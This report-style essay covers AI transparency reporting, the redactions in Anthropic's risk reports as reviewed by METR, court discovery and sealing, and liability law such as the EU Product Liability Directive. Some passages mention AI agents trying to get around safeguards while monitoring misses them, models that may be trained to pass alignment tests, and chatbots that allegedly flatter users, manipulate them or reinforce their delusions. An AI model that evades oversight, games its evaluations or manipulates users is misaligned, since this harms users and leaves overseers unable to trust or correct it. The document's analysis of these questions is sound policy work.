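The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

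The review was fairly light, with reviewers working only from the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR says the company's comments changed none of the conclusions.

An earlier review by METR (2026) found an error in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had used a survey of its staff to argue that its models couldn't automate research, but had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also found the survey too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about the risk. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field.

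In November METR published two more documents, this time on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. It added that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold the company had set.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that an overall speedup above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been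 more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was accurate, but it presented an uncertain estimate as clearly below the threshold.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was based on more than two months of access to internal data and staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised them. Readers can't check whether the redacted evidence supports the estimate of two times better than it supports 1.3.

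Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since a recipe for faster AI research would be valuable to competitors and publishing it could increase the danger that the assessment was meant to measure. That reason is weaker for withholding examples of poor monitoring, although some of those could help an attacker. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might go rogue. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

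In both August examples, the public text was more reassuring than the private evidence. Two examples from one company can't show how common this is, and they are known only because Anthropic let a reviewer compare the versions. Critics have no similar comparisons to quote for companies that don't admit reviewers.

### Scoring companies on disclosure

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about how the company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A company gets one point for each item it discloses adequately.

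*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that companies' average transparency score had fallen to 40, after rising from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened after people started using their models.

The fall looks dramatic partly because the list of companies changed. The 2025 edition dropped several open developers with high scores and added Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, all of which scored low. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their average fell only from about 55 to 49. Of those nine, IBM and Writer rose sharply, while the other seven fell by about 15 points on average, with the largest drops at Mistral and Meta. Many of the questions also changed, so some of those seven may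 have disclosed as much as before but scored lower because the new questions were harder. Most of the nine probably did become less open, but the index can't show by how much.

The index measures whether a company discloses something, and a company can earn a point by disclosing a bad result. IBM's score of 95 is therefore not evidence that its models fail less often than xAI's. The answers to individual questions are more useful than the total for finding failures. CalMatters reported that only three of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition regularly carried out incident reports.

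All these scores predate SB 53, which took effect the following month. The law's release reports could raise the scores a little, since the reports cover some of the same topics as the index, such as intended uses and risk assessments. They won't raise scores on training data or on how people use a model after its release. Rishi Bommasani, who also works on the index, told CalMatters that the law's practical effect would depend heavily on how the state enforced it.

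### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The EU has tried compulsory transparency on a much larger scale with online platforms. Its Digital Services Act requires them to publish regular reports on how they moderate content. When a platform removes or restricts a user's content, it must also explain the decision to the user and, unless it is a small company, send a copy of the explanation to a public database.

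Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. Unlike most AI records, these can be downloaded by anyone, and every platform fills in the same form.

Comparing platforms is still difficult. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), Drolsbach and Pröllochs examined two months of data and found that TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. TikTok might have more harmful content, stricter rules or better detection, or it might count a decision where X doesn't. The records don't show which of these explains the gap. They also leave out the harmful posts that a platform missed. People outside the platforms can measure moderation activity per user, but they have no count of the harmful posts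 that moderators should have found.

Comparing the two kinds of disclosure revealed more than the amount disclosed. Trujillo and colleagues checked the database against the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them at X. In the database, X attributed all its decisions to people, but its transparency report described software that detects violations automatically. Outsiders could find this inconsistency because X had answered the same question in both places.

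The European Commission later standardised the transparency reports. Platforms had to start collecting data in a common format in July 2025, almost two years after the largest platforms began reporting, and the first reports in that format appeared in early 2026. Earlier records remain hard to compare with later ones. SB 53 has no common format, so Californian researchers may have the same difficulty comparing several years of safety frameworks and release reports.

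### Reports as a baseline for later failures

Critics object that such reports mostly describe procedures and successes. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about the risks of the most capable models that outsiders could verify or refute. She adds that when companies publish scores on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra took part in the Hugging Face inquiry, so she knows how much a company's raw records can differ from its summary of them.

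Defenders of these reports can reply that even a dull one records what the company claimed on a certain date, so people can compare a later failure with that claim. This happened with Anthropic's count of three break-ins, which the company had to correct publicly, and with GPT-5.3-Codex, where the dispute began only because OpenAI had already written down its rule.

The reply works only for claims that a failure could contradict. Suppose a company reports that its monitoring catches 95% of its agents' attempts to get around a safeguard, and outsiders later learn of four attempts, three of which the monitoring missed. If those four are typical, the published figure is almost certainly wrong, because monitoring that catches 95% of attempts would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of missing at least three of four. If the company had written only that its monitoring was "robust", the same four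 cases would prove very little.

Readers can also directly compare verdicts across reports only if the thresholds stay the same. Anthropic's August report used new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons, so a reader comparing its verdicts with those from February has to work out how much of any change comes from the models and how much from the thresholds, though Anthropic did list the changes at the start. Rerunning old tests on new models, as Anthropic did with test awareness, makes the comparison much easier.

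Even a precise and stable figure can mislead outsiders, because they mostly hear about the failures that monitoring missed. If a company's agents made 80 attempts and its monitoring caught 95% of them, about four would still get through, and three of those could easily become public. Those three failures could make the published figure look wrong even though it was correct. Only the company knows whether there were four attempts or 80, so a useful report would give the number of attempts caught as well as the percentage.

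## Liability and the evidence that lawsuits bring out or keep hidden

A company chooses most of what goes into its transparency reports. If someone sues, a court can make the company hand over much of what it left out, including internal messages, test results and logs. The opposing lawyers may then learn exactly how a product failed, but they often aren't allowed to tell anyone else.

### Who sees what during a lawsuit

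An American lawsuit begins with a complaint, a normally public document in which the people suing (the plaintiffs) say what happened and why the company is responsible. No court has tested its claims yet, but it may quote evidence the plaintiffs already have. In a chatbot case, that evidence can be the whole conversation, because the user's phone or account often holds a copy.

During discovery, each side requests documents and questions the other's witnesses under oath. The company usually first asks the judge for a protective order limiting who can read the material and how they can use it. The public used to see more of this stage. According to Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019), court rules required lawyers to file discovery evidence with the court until changes in the 1980s and 1990s let them exchange it privately.

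Some of the evidence a company hands over in a lawsuit becomes public when one side attaches it to a motion, such as a request to dismiss the case. This is often a tiny fraction of the total, and the judge may seal it. Nearly all big product liability cases end before trial, and evidence that hasn't come out by then may stay secret indefinitely.

| Stage | What it produces | Who normally sees it |
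|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Allegations and the plaintiffs' own evidence | Anyone |
| Discovery | Internal messages, test results, logs and sworn testimony | The lawyers, their experts and sometimes their clients |
| Motions before trial | Legal arguments with selected documents attached | Anyone, unless the judge seals them |
| Settlement | An agreement, often confidential | The two sides |
| Trial | Exhibits, testimony and a verdict | Anyone, with exceptions for trade secrets and private details |

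### The crash data that Tesla couldn't find

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on drove past the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had looked away to pick up a dropped phone. According to Electrek (2025), a news site critical of Tesla's conduct in the case, the car sent the company a "collision snapshot" of its sensor data within about three minutes, then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

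The plaintiffs didn't get this snapshot for more than five years. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre two months after the crash, where an employee told him the data were corrupted. In 2024 the plaintiffs retrieved the computers from the police and hired a hacker known for recovering data from wrecked Teslas. Working from a copy, he found the key data within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody at the company had probably taken steps to delete its central copy, but Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

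The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, and had planned a path through the place where the couple stood. ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, gives the car's speed as about 62 miles an hour. If the speed was constant, those detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla argued from the video that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs argued from it that the system had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. Neither side could have made its argument in this detail from a police report.

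In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports more than $42 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data, but she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of recovering it. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". In February 2026 the judge refused to set the verdict aside, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026). Three state attorneys general have since asked an appeals court to overturn or reduce the award.

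The trial made hours of testimony public, and it took place only because the families turned down a confidential settlement. Other plaintiffs have accepted one. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Tesla settled with the family of a teenager about a month before a California trial over another Autopilot crash. In September 2026, Tesla settled a case about a Model S that drove into a parked fire truck (Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). It also settled a lawsuit over a fatal Full Self-Driving crash on undisclosed terms, according to The Next Web's *Tesla settles a fatal Full Self-Driving crash lawsuit*. What those plaintiffs' lawyers learned about the cars will probably not become public.

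A grieving family can reasonably accept a settlement, since it might otherwise wait years and then lose. Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. But settlements make the public evidence about Autopilot depend partly on which families can afford to refuse them. Outside experts may also be less able to help in future. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened access to its crash data, and that he could no longer extract the snapshot from a car that crashed in the same way.

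### Chatbot conversations and company documents

Lawsuits over chatbots usually start with better evidence than lawsuits over cars, because a chatbot produces text and the user often has a copy. When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, her complaint quoted his messages with one of its chatbots. Character.AI later settled, so no trial tested what the company had known about such conversations. Kentucky sued the company in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot.

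Many of the suits against OpenAI also rely on conversations with ChatGPT. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports on one that a mother filed after her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. It posted the complaints online, so anyone can read the plaintiffs' allegations without waiting for a regulator's report.

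A conversation can show what the model wrote, but not why or whether the company expected it. Fortune (2025) reported that seven lawsuits in November 2025 claimed OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Most of the roughly dozen cases in NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* make the same claim. Discovery could show whether the warnings existed, how specific they were and what managers did about them. Until documents come out, each complaint that repeats the claim shouldn't count as separate evidence for it, particularly because the same law firms filed several of them.

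The suits also can't show how often ChatGPT does harm. Lawyers choose cases in which something terrible happened and the messages look bad, and nobody sues over a conversation that helped prevent a suicide. OpenAI could estimate a rate from its own records, and plaintiffs could ask for that estimate in discovery. If the company hasn't made one, it may have nothing to hand over except the raw conversations, which include private details about people unconnected to the case.

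Victims of a shooting don't have the shooter's messages. In February 2026, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured 27. Victims, their families and the provincial government sued OpenAI in California over the shooter's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI tried to keep the conversations out of the public record, but a judge ordered their release (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

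Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on 3 December that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had not given specific and compelling reasons for secrecy (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). She thought a blanket request was particularly inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the messages. She also rejected OpenAI's argument based on the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law. She set 8 December for the release and allowed narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested, of some identifying details and any operational guidance on weapons or explosives. Such redactions are a sensible way to treat dangerous material because researchers can still see how the model responded as the conversation developed.

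Katz (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*, reports on internal OpenAI messages in which employees of OpenAI and Microsoft warned that AI products could replace journalism. The messages became public in September in the copyright suit by news organisations. They don't concern a safety failure, but they show that candid remarks at an AI company can end up in the press, and staff elsewhere will have noticed.

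The same case shows how hard it is to check whether a company has handed over everything. In July the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT conversations and of concealing for two years that it had tools for finding their articles in its data (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). These are an opponent's accusations, but any plaintiff has to know that a log or search tool exists before asking for it, as the Benavides family's lawyers found.

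### What social media companies had to disclose

Lawsuits over social media are several years ahead of those over chatbots. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction and ordered them to pay damages. According to McGregor, the parties to about 2,000 other suits were waiting for the result. The trial showed the public internal documents and how executives explained them.

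Lawyers for school districts had already disclosed some of Meta's research in a related federal case. Their brief, which became public in November 2025, described a 2020 study, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The lawyers said Meta then called off the research, while Meta said it had stopped because the study's method was flawed. At that point outsiders could read the lawyers' account but not the documents, so they could not judge whether the method was flawed. Meta objected that the request to unseal the documents was too broad.

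This finding came from an experiment that Meta had chosen to run, not from an incident, so no incident-reporting duty would have produced it. An AI developer considering a similar experiment, such as one on whether heavy chatbot users become more isolated, now knows that plaintiffs may quote the result. In terms of the testing model, the litigation has made it riskier for developers to have a record of the kind of research that outsiders can't do themselves.

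### State attorneys general as plaintiffs

A state attorney general can demand documents before filing a suit. In June 2026, a group of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI through New York's attorney general. The subpoena covers advertising, user engagement, health data, children and older people, the company's models and its internal policies, according to the Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*. The states can investigate harms that no individual user could prove, because they don't need a grieving family to supply a copy of a conversation.

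Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). According to the Attorney General, state prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections, including parental controls and break reminders, and will keep adding safeguards.

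In these suits, the states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about safety and failing to disclose known risks. To prove that, they have to compare what the company told the public with what it knew. That makes internal tests, user complaints and staff warnings relevant, even if nobody can prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) indicates that the states also object to the company's agents, so discovery could extend beyond chatbots to security incidents that California's reporting law didn't cover.

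According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a copy of a report by the newsletter Platformer, seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who took part in litigation against Meta in 2023. But they filed in eight separate state courts, so eight judges may have to decide what to seal, and any one of them could make a document public.

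Settlements could still end a lawsuit before all the evidence comes out. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay 47 states up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026), in the middle of a trial about whether it had hidden or played down harm to children (Law360, *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*). The states will get money and changes to Facebook and Instagram sooner than they otherwise would have, but the public won't hear the rest of the trial.

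A settlement can require disclosure instead of preventing it. When cigarette makers settled with 46 states in 1998, they released more than 26 million pages of internal records, which Reuters says informed public-health measures in 160 countries. The states suing OpenAI want changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages. Some also want limits on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A similar archive of OpenAI's records would be more useful to researchers than any AI reporting law now in force, and the states could ask for one without new legislation.

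### Sealed evidence

Reuters examined the 115 largest groups of product-liability suits that US federal courts had combined over 20 years. They covered nearly 250,000 claims of death or injury from drugs, cars, medical devices and other products. Judges let the parties file evidence about public health and safety under seal in 55 of the 115 groups (48%), according to Claims Journal's version of the analysis (2019). In 85% of those cases, the judge gave no explanation. In at least 31 of the 115, judges sealed entire arguments about the strength of the evidence, although a legal brief is rarely confidential in full. Reuters' *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019) adds that protective orders in 45 cases let the parties mark almost any document as confidential.

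These figures understate the secrecy in one respect, because they count only evidence filed with the court, and most discovery material is never filed.

American law presumes that court records are public, and most courts must weigh a request for secrecy against the public interest. Levine (2019), one of the Reuters journalists, told Congress that judges seldom do so. The main reason is that nobody in the courtroom has much reason to object. The company wants to protect its reputation, the plaintiffs' lawyers want the documents quickly and have to put their own clients first, and a busy judge is glad to avoid another dispute.

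Court secrecy kept evidence about the painkiller OxyContin hidden for more than a decade. West Virginia sued its maker, Purdue Pharma, in 2001 and obtained thousands of pages of internal records. In 2004 the judge ruled that the evidence could convince a jury that Purdue's marketing was dangerously false, but he kept that evidence sealed. Purdue then settled for $10 million. At least 16 other judges also allowed secrecy without explaining why. The evidence became public only in 2016, after somebody leaked it to the Los Angeles Times. It showed that the drug often wore off well before the 12 hours Purdue advertised, which encouraged patients to take more.

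About 245,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses in those 12 years. Many of those deaths involved other opioids, so no one can say how many openness would have prevented, and Reuters doesn't claim it would have prevented them all. Still, doctors were choosing doses without information that a court had already found persuasive.

Secrecy can also keep evidence from regulators. A Mississippi lawyer who had received more than 250 boxes of Purdue's records wanted to show 21 documents to the FDA. Purdue refused, and in 2010 a judge agreed that the documents were confidential. Vehicle regulators have handled this better. In 2016 NHTSA published guidance for judges on confidentiality exemptions that let lawyers share safety records with the agency. The next year it opened an investigation into Goodyear tires, which a judge had helped make possible by releasing the company's records. A standard exemption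 would suit AI cases, because it would let lawyers alert the authorities to a defect without giving trade secrets to competitors or attack methods to criminals. It would not help researchers, who would still have to wait for the documents to become public.

Florida and Texas limit the sealing of health and safety records, so Florida's suit against OpenAI could be more informative than suits in other states.

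### Lawyers and incident records

The prospect of discovery also affects what companies write down. In his June 2026 article, McGregor attributes companies' reluctance to share incidents to this risk. A person suing for damages has to establish a harm, and an incident record describes one, so the companies that understand the failures best have the most reason not to document them.

He doesn't think companies ignore failures altogether. Many collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which avoid words like "harm" and "incident". These records are useful, but the wording gives limited protection because plaintiffs can request bug reports in discovery too. It could also make the records less useful to others, since a list of flaws may not show whether anyone got hurt.

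McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. He is working with the non-profit Arcadia Impact on how to do this. Involving lawyers is attractive partly because of attorney-client privilege, under which a court can't normally make a client reveal confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice.

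Privilege protects a communication but not the facts in it. Suppose a company's logs show that its chatbot described methods of self-harm to 40 users. If an engineer writes to the company's lawyer to ask whether this creates a legal risk, the message is probably privileged. The logs aren't, and the engineer would have to answer questions about them under oath. It is less clear whether an analysis of the cause is privileged. In 2020 a US court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar analysis for business reasons.

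A company can also lose the protection of privilege. In November 2025, OpenAI lost it for communications about its deletion of two datasets of books, according to *OpenAI hit with another newspaper copyright lawsuit* (2025) on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows copyright suits against AI companies.

McGregor's advice is probably good for a company's own customers. An engineer who receives a new requirement will fix the product, but if nobody dares to write anything down, the engineer receives nothing. Still, the arrangement produces little usable evidence, because other developers don't learn about the failure and a regulator sees at most the resulting requirement. The company itself may also learn less, since an instruction to block a type of answer is less informative than an account of what happened when the model gave one. Lawyers who control the process may prefer a phone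 call to a written analysis.

McGregor offers all this as a response to political reality. His ideal is a culture in which people can report failures without blame, as in aviation. He also recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, because companies already accept that sharing information about security weaknesses helps everyone, whereas a government archive of harms would look like help for plaintiffs.

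### What hospitals and police learn from being sued

Fear of lawsuits may not be the main reason that institutions keep quiet, though McGregor's explanation is plausible. American hospitals are a good test, because patients have sued them for decades and doctors have long said that malpractice suits discourage openness. To test this belief, Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, surveyed more than 400 people who handle risk, claims and quality in health care, and interviewed dozens more, for *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013).

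An article published by UCLA reports that hospitals used to be secretive about lawsuits and errors but have become more open. More than 80% of the hospitals in the study had a policy of apologising to patients when errors occur. Hospitals became more open while patients could still sue, so openness is possible under the threat of liability.

Hospitals also learned from lawsuits about errors they had missed. According to an extract from her work quoted by Patrick Malone Law, these were often mistakes in diagnosis or treatment whose effects appeared later, which internal reporting systems aren't designed to catch. Such mistakes resemble the AI errors that are never recorded as events. A patient whose scan an algorithm misread may not find out until a year later, and may then hire a lawyer.

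In a newspaper article, Schwartz (2013) acknowledges that doctors and nurses notoriously underreport errors, but says studies have found that the threat of litigation isn't responsible. If that is right, abolishing liability would not make them report more. People have other reasons for not reporting errors, such as being busy, embarrassed or doubtful that anyone will act. Schwartz also acknowledges that too few patients sue for malpractice data to give an accurate picture of a hospital's failings, and that the amount they receive may have little to do with the merits of the claim.

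Her findings may overstate how open hospitals are, because the people she surveyed are responsible for safety and claims and have a reason to describe their hospitals as open. Apologising to one patient also discloses much less than publishing a root cause analysis. And some internal hospital reviews have special legal protections that AI companies mostly lack. The studies are strong evidence that liability doesn't always silence institutions, but they don't measure how much it discourages an AI developer from running a test.

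Evidence from policing suggests a different obstacle. In *What Police Learn from Lawsuits*, Schwartz found that most American police departments learn little from suits against their officers because nobody collects and analyses the information. In *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence*, she adds that officials rarely have much useful information about these suits, and that some departments systematically ignore it. She told Michigan Public (2023) that she first noticed the problem as a lawyer suing New York's corrections department, when the officers she questioned didn't know how many times people had sued them and the details stayed with the city's lawyers.

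A few police departments track lawsuits from the first claim to the verdict. These suits have revealed misconduct that nobody had reported, and discovery has often produced fuller information than the departments' own investigations. *Introspection Through Litigation* (Schwartz, 2015) argues more generally that organisations can learn about their own behaviour from being sued.

AI companies may or may not learn from lawsuits. They have more reason to than most police departments because they pay their own damages. But if the legal department handles every incident, as McGregor recommends, what it learns may stay there. His plan depends on the lawyers passing the lessons on to engineers, and most police departments never took the equivalent step.

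### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes it easier for injured people to obtain evidence from the makers of software. It replaces a law from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, so it doesn't cover an AI system already on sale before then, though it may cover a later version. It counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to their property and the loss of personal data files. They have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

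Many European legal systems have nothing like American discovery. Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company being sued to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must consider trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. This could matter a great deal for AI, because a company could otherwise comply by delivering millions of lines of unexplained logs.

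If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. Suppose a man becomes delusional after months of conversation with a chatbot and a doctor diagnoses a psychiatric illness. He shows the court his messages, and the court orders the company to produce its tests of how the model responds to delusional users. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. If such a defect typically causes this kind of illness, the court also presumes that it caused the man's illness. The company can try to rebut both presumptions, but it now has to produce evidence to do so. A commentary from Chambers, a legal publisher, calls this a powerful incentive to cooperate.

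The presumption has a gap because Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a company that never ran the tests has none to disclose. Another presumption partly fills this gap. If a claimant shows that a defect or its effect is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, for example because the technology is complex, the court must presume it. A company without records may then have no way to defend itself.

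An invented example shows when this would change a company's behaviour. A company expects 100 claims of equal size. Its product was defective in 50 of them, and detailed logs would reveal which 50. The table gives the number of claims the company loses.

| Rule | The company kept logs | The company kept no logs |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant must prove the defect | 50 | 20 |
| The court presumes a defect unless the company disproves it | 50 | 80 |

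If claimants have to prove everything, the company is better off without logs, because 30 people with good claims can't prove them. Under the presumption, it is better off with logs, because it can use them to defeat the 50 bad claims. But if the product had been defective in 90 of the 100 cases, the company would lose 90 cases with logs and would prefer to have no logs. The presumption therefore gives companies with sound products a stronger reason to keep records than it gives other companies.

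The directive also discourages deliberate ignorance by setting an objective standard for when a defect was undiscoverable. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, so it gains nothing by skipping a test that others know how to run. People can generally bring claims up to ten years after a product goes on sale, which gives companies a reason to keep records for about that long, although EU privacy law limits how long they can keep users' conversations.

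All of this helps claimants more than the public. The directive doesn't require anyone to publish the evidence, and courts can protect trade secrets during and after a case. European lawsuits may therefore produce good causal detail that only the parties and the judge can read. The first cases are also probably years away, because someone has to be harmed by a new product, discover the cause and sue.

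In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered some of the remaining harms. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume fault in some cases where a company refused. It would have applied to claims based on a company's fault, including discrimination claims, against businesses that use AI as well as those that make it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant who suspects that a hiring tool rejected her because of her ethnicity can't use the Product Liability Directive, because it doesn't cover the loss of a job opportunity. She has to rely on anti-discrimination laws and national procedure.

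## Rules that prescribe outcomes

If the EU's new liability rules don't help a job applicant, the applicant has to rely on anti-discrimination law, the oldest outcome rule that applies to AI hiring tools. A ban on discrimination produces no information until someone measures how a tool treats different groups. The employer or its software supplier usually has the data to measure this, but a company that finds a breach has produced evidence against itself.

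### The impact ratio

American regulators compare groups using the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 30 women and 50 men. The selection rates are 0.3 and 0.5, so the women's impact ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

Under a federal guideline called the four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The tool in the example would have to advance 40 women to reach 0.8. An employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and a higher one doesn't prove that its hiring is lawful. Ratios from small samples can also mislead. If 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men advance, the ratio is again 0.6, but chance could easily explain the gap.

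Because the law doesn't require intent, an employer can't defend itself by saying it never checked. But checking can make a rejected applicant's case easier to prove, and this added legal risk is the cost of the record in the testing inequality. If the employer calculates a ratio of 0.6 and keeps using the tool while it looks for a replacement, the applicant's lawyers can obtain its spreadsheets in discovery. If it never checked, they would have to reconstruct the figures from raw applications, and might fail if the employer never recorded applicants' sex.

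### New York City's bias audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates or decide promotions must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and race every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants about the tool. The fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

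New York's Local Law 144 requires the measurement but sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although it might be breaking federal discrimination law. New York left the limit to other laws, which other officials enforce.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) counted how many employers had posted audits a few months after the law took effect. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. After checks and a follow-up survey, the total was 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

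### Why so many audits are missing

The other 95% of employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because they have a great deal of discretion over whether it covers them. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer bases 40% of its decision on a software score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a work sample, and nobody outside the company can see these weights. That employer needs an audit, but it wouldn't if it counted the score and the interview at 40% each, even though the software is identical.

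Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". Someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, decided it was exempt or doesn't use such a tool. Civil society groups had warned the city about this. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that the groups had often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" wording behind these conditions, while industry wanted to keep it.

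Fear of discrimination suits could also explain the missing audits. Suppose an employer's audit shows a ratio of 0.6, and the employer thinks that posting it would add ten percentage points to its chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit (both lawsuit figures are invented). Posting would then cost it $500,000 on average. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, so an employer certain to be fined that much would do slightly better by posting. If the chance of that fine is 5%, not posting would cost about $27,000 on average. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give adverse-impact cases low priority, which lowers the risk of posting somewhat, but applicants can still sue.

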